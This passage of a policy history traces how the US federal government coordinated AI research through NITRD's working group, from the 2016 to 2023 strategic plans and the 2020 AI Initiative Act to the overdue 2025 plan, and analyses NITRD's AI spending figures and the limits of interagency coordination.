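The AI working group reported to both the NITRD Subcommittee and the ML/AI Subcommittee, which carried out the Select Committee's decisions. In 2016 the only visible link between the ML/AI Subcommittee and the drafters had been Michael Garris, who belonged to both groups. The new arrangement made the link official and put the two subcommittees, which were equal in rank, under a body with more senior members that could settle disagreements between them.

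The Select Committee had modest formal powers. In its charter, the National Science and Technology Council told it to facilitate planning, advise on priorities, encourage agency programs and coordinate with other committees. The charter did not let it move money between agencies. But officials from OSTP, NSF and DARPA chaired it, under secretaries and the director of IARPA held the other agency seats, and OMB also had a seat. These officials could change their own agencies' plans, which mattered more than the committee's formal powers.

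### The workforce study

The plan's second recommendation was to study how many AI researchers the country had and needed. There is no sign that NITRD completed such a study. In May 2024 NITRD listed six publications that the AI working group had coordinated or inherited, and none was a workforce study. They were the three editions of the plan, a progress report and two reports on a cybersecurity workshop.

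Another agency could have done similar work under a different name. But both later editions of the plan kept "better understand the national AI R&D workforce needs" as Strategy 7, which is some evidence that no one had answered the question. By 2023, the summary of that strategy had also moved away from counting researchers and toward training and the skills people need to work with AI.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, discussed below, asked the Labor Department and the statistical agencies to study AI's effect on workers in general, not the supply of AI researchers.

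### The 2019 and 2023 editions

NITRD began updating the plan three months after the AI working group's approval. In September 2018 the NCO published a request for information on behalf of the Select Committee, asking whether the plan needed revision and which aims to add, remove or change. This time respondents had an existing plan to comment on. *NITRD Request for Information on the AI Strategic Plan* (Douglas, 2018) described the request for computing researchers.

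The Select Committee discussed a summary of the responses on 30 November. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), the AI working group was to draft the new edition and work out how to track its implementation. The second task addressed a weakness of the 2016 Plan, which had no way to show whether agencies followed it.

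The new edition, published in June 2019, kept all seven strategies and added an eighth on partnerships between government and the private sector. This was a noticeable change of emphasis, because the plan had been built around research that industry would not fund. The two ideas are compatible, since a company may share data or computing power for research that it would not pay for alone.

That November the government published a progress report. NITRD's summary, *2016–2019 Progress Report*, describes the report as covering agencies' research by strategy and then by sector, with details of what each agency had contributed. The report was useful as an inventory but weaker as an evaluation, because its three main messages did not identify which strategies were lagging. They were that federal investment was broad, that the country benefited from having many agencies involved, and that the research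 had produced breakthroughs.

The 2023 edition appeared in May, after a request for information in February 2022. It added a ninth strategy, on international collaboration, and put much more weight on risk. Its executive summary states that to seize AI's opportunities "the Nation must first work to manage its risks" (*National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, 2023, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies).

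Strategy 4 kept its title, "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems", in all three editions of the plan, but its summary changed. In 2016 the summary began with a condition: "Before AI systems are in widespread use, assurance is needed" that they will operate safely. By 2023 the summary had dropped this condition and called for more knowledge of how to design trustworthy systems and test them. That was realistic, since AI systems were already in widespread use, but it was a weaker demand.

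The 2023 edition also extended its coverage of risk from Strategies 3 and 4 to most of the plan. Strategy 1 included measuring and managing the risks of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), and Strategy 2 included preventing harmful misuse by people. Strategy 6 tied technical standards to two federal documents on AI risks and rights. An agency could therefore justify a project on AI risks under almost any heading, but this made it even harder to tell how much the government was spending on safety.

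### The National AI Initiative Act

Congress put federal AI coordination into law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Congress gave OSTP the main coordinating job, according to a hearing paper by the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). A new National AI Initiative Office was to oversee the work and carry out the Act.

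NITRD had a narrower role. The AI working group continued to coordinate research investment, now under the direction of the new office and the NITRD Subcommittee. NITRD also took on the annual report to Congress that the Act requires, which it combines with its existing annual budget report. The report is supposed to cover the National AI Research Institutes, research centers that the Act authorized. The latest edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), discusses the institutes in a single sentence in its main text, which refers readers to an NSF web page.

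The Act made NITRD's reporting a legal duty but left authority with other bodies. It also added a third superior for the AI working group, which already answered to the two subcommittees.

### The plan that has not appeared

In 2025 the second Trump administration had the NCO run two public consultations within three months. The first, in February, was for the AI Action Plan, a general policy document that Trump had ordered in January. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) invited comments on any AI policy topic, including data centers, copyright and export controls. In 2016 OSTP had run the broad consultation itself, while NITRD dealt only with research. Faisal D'Souza, the Task Force's technical coordinator in 2016, was the contact for both 2025 notices.

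The April notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was much closer to the Task Force's original assignment. The NCO asked how to rewrite the 2023 edition of the research plan, particularly to cover "areas that industry is unlikely to address". The notice also made the familiar argument that companies preferred quick returns, while government-funded research had produced neural networks and reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) before either was commercially useful.

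Unlike in 2016, the NCO wanted priorities for the next three to five years, a short period for a plan justified mainly by the fact that companies won't wait decades. A plan can fund long research and still need revising every few years, but the short period may have encouraged people to suggest projects with early results. The NCO's long list of possible priorities included security and reliability but did not mention safety or ethics, which was another difference from 2016.

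The Action Plan, released in July 2025, called for a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan "led by OSTP", according to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). For the new plan, it prioritized research that might lead to entirely new approaches to AI, and work on AI interpretability, control and robustness, meaning the ability to understand why a system does what it does, keep it under control and make it resist attacks. The White House's reason was that developers often could not explain a model's output, which made advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. These priorities are closer to the Task Force's short passage on long-term safety than the April notice was.

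OSTP does not appear to have published the new plan by early December 2026, more than nineteen months after the April notice. On *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, its page of the 333 responses, NITRD still wrote that the plan "will map out" federal research. In late October 2026, NITRD listed the RFI among the working group's activities but did not list a resulting plan. Earlier editions took four months (2016), nine months (2019) and fifteen months (2023) from the request for comments to publication.

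The research plan is easy to confuse with another promised document. In August 2026 OSTP published a national security science and technology strategy that lists "interpretability and control" as a critical part of AI. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) noted that OSTP and the National Security Council still had to produce more detailed strategies for the technologies in the August document, including AI. The AI document would be a security strategy, although its subject could overlap with the research plan's.

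No official explanation for the delay is available. The White House may no longer have much use for the plan. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the directors of OMB and OSTP sent agency heads a memo listing AI and quantum computing as the top research priorities for fiscal 2027. Agencies have good reason to follow the memo because the OMB director reviews their budgets. The memo and the Action Plan already covered most of what a new research plan would contain.

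The AI working group still exists, but it is now called the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new name refers to AI in general, not only to systems smarter than people. The group has 32 participating agencies and four co-chairs, who come from the Department of Energy, NASA, NSF and NIST. Defense and intelligence agencies no longer have a co-chair.

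### How NITRD counts AI spending

Agencies report their computing research to NITRD in twelve subject categories, called Program Component Areas. One is AI, but a good deal of AI work belongs to projects with another main purpose, such as a medical database that uses machine learning. Agencies report all the funding for those projects under the category that fits their main purpose, then estimate how much of it supports AI. NITRD publishes the estimates in a separate table.

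The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from the May 2026 supplement. The 2024 and 2025 totals are sums of its two sets of figures.

| Fiscal year | AI category | AI work in other categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (actual) | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025 (estimated) | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026 (requested) | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

The National Science and Technology Council's $2.8 billion figure for the 2026 AI research request therefore consists of the AI category plus about $1 billion from outside it. The request for the AI category is 22% below the 2025 estimate, and the request for the rest is 46% below.

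The total requested for AI is 33% below the 2025 estimate, as is the total for all other computing research, although the Council presented the request as a focused investment in the Action Plan's priorities. The AI category on its own did better than average, as did computing infrastructure (down 25%) and electronics (up 18%). The contrast within AI is sharpest at NSF, whose overall computing request fell by 57% while its AI category fell by 25%. NSF seems to have protected projects mainly about AI while cutting many that used it.

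The estimates for other categories are also rough. The National Institutes of Health accounts for more than half of that column, and it apparently applies fixed percentages. It counted 40.3% of its large-scale data research as AI in 2024, 2025 and the 2026 request, and its shares for computing infrastructure and human-computer interaction didn't change either. If NIH had counted projects one by one, the shares would almost certainly have moved a little. Using fixed percentages is a reasonable shortcut, but the resulting figures can't show whether NIH's data research is using more AI than before.

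A request is also only the president's proposal, and Congress decides what agencies get. According to the supplement, its 2026 numbers may differ from final spending. The Council gave two reasons for the apparent fall. Actual spending on priority areas tends to be higher than requested, and the administration was looking for savings. The supplement contains no enacted figures for 2026, although it came out a year after the budget request and more than halfway through the fiscal year, too late to help agencies plan that year's research together.

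Past requests are hard to compare with actual spending because official totals don't always cover the same things. Petersen (2024), in *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence*, reported from NITRD's second progress report that agencies had requested $3.1 billion for AI research in fiscal 2024. The actual total in the table is $3.9 billion, or $3.1 billion without the Pentagon. NITRD's online budget dashboard leaves defense out. If the request did too, agencies got almost exactly what they asked for, but if it included defense, spending exceeded the request by about a quarter.

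The 2016 Plan's estimate of $1.1 billion for 2015 is even harder to compare with later figures. The AI category for 2024 is about twice that amount, and the wider total is three and a half times as much. Neither comparison reliably measures growth, because NITRD had no AI category in 2015 and the Task Force did not explain what it counted as "AI-related" or which agencies it included. NITRD's categories have also changed since then, and its whole budget has grown from an estimated $4.49 billion in fiscal 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal NITRD Program*, to $11.2 billion in 2024. Some of that growth must be real, but part of it is inflation, and some may come from agencies reporting research that they had previously left out. Federal spending on AI research has very likely risen since 2015, but these figures do not show by how much.

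Newer pledges may be even harder to count under NITRD's AI category. The category might capture only part of the $5 billion described in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), because money for using AI in biology or physics is not necessarily money for research on AI. Kovac also reported in July that overall federal research funding was set to decline in 2027.

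### What coordination can do without a budget

The AI working group's most solid results are a workshop and a grant directory, which agencies could share at little expense. The workshop, held in June 2019, covered AI and cybersecurity. The Center for Data Innovation had complained that NITRD's plans left out the connection between the two. The searchable directory of federal AI grant programs opened in December 2021 and listed 140 programs in May 2024. Researchers can look up which strategy each program supports and whether it advances AI itself or applies AI to another field.

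The directory comes close to the tracking system that the Select Committee asked for in 2018, but it counts programs rather than spending. NITRD's budget tables list spending by agency and category. Ten years after the 2016 Plan, the published figures still don't show how much the government spends on AI safety research.

Agencies can also pool resources when one of them takes the lead. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private organizations have contributed to the National AI Research Resource, an NSF program that gives researchers access to computing power and data. The program has supported more than 600 research teams, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Each agency contributes what it already has, so no agency needs the power to take money from another.

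Coordination has worked less well where agencies had to act on instructions from above. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that some agencies did not know they had been chosen to carry out duties under a Trump executive order on AI, the technology news site FedScoop reported. OSTP and the Select Committee were responsible for choosing them. GAO recommended that OSTP tell the agencies, but OSTP disagreed because nothing required it to do so. This was a basic failure of coordination, though it reflects more on the Select Committee's system than on NITRD, and the duties went beyond research.

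Outside advisers also thought the system needed strengthening. In 2023 the National AI Advisory Committee included better "leadership, coordination, and funding" across the government among its 14 objectives. In 2025 GAO searched laws, executive orders and organization charts to identify which groups oversaw or advised on federal AI and what each did.

The Wilson Center's audit of the 2025 Action Plan found a similar pattern. By late August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly implemented 54. It did best on recommendations that a single department could complete by issuing a document, and less well on those that depended on appropriations or long-term cooperation between agencies. The overdue research plan doesn't quite fit this pattern, because the Action Plan asked OSTP to publish a document.

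None of these studies measured whether the AI working group changed what agencies funded. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviews NITRD's coordination from time to time, but the latest review NITRD lists is from January 2021, the month the National AI Initiative Act became law.
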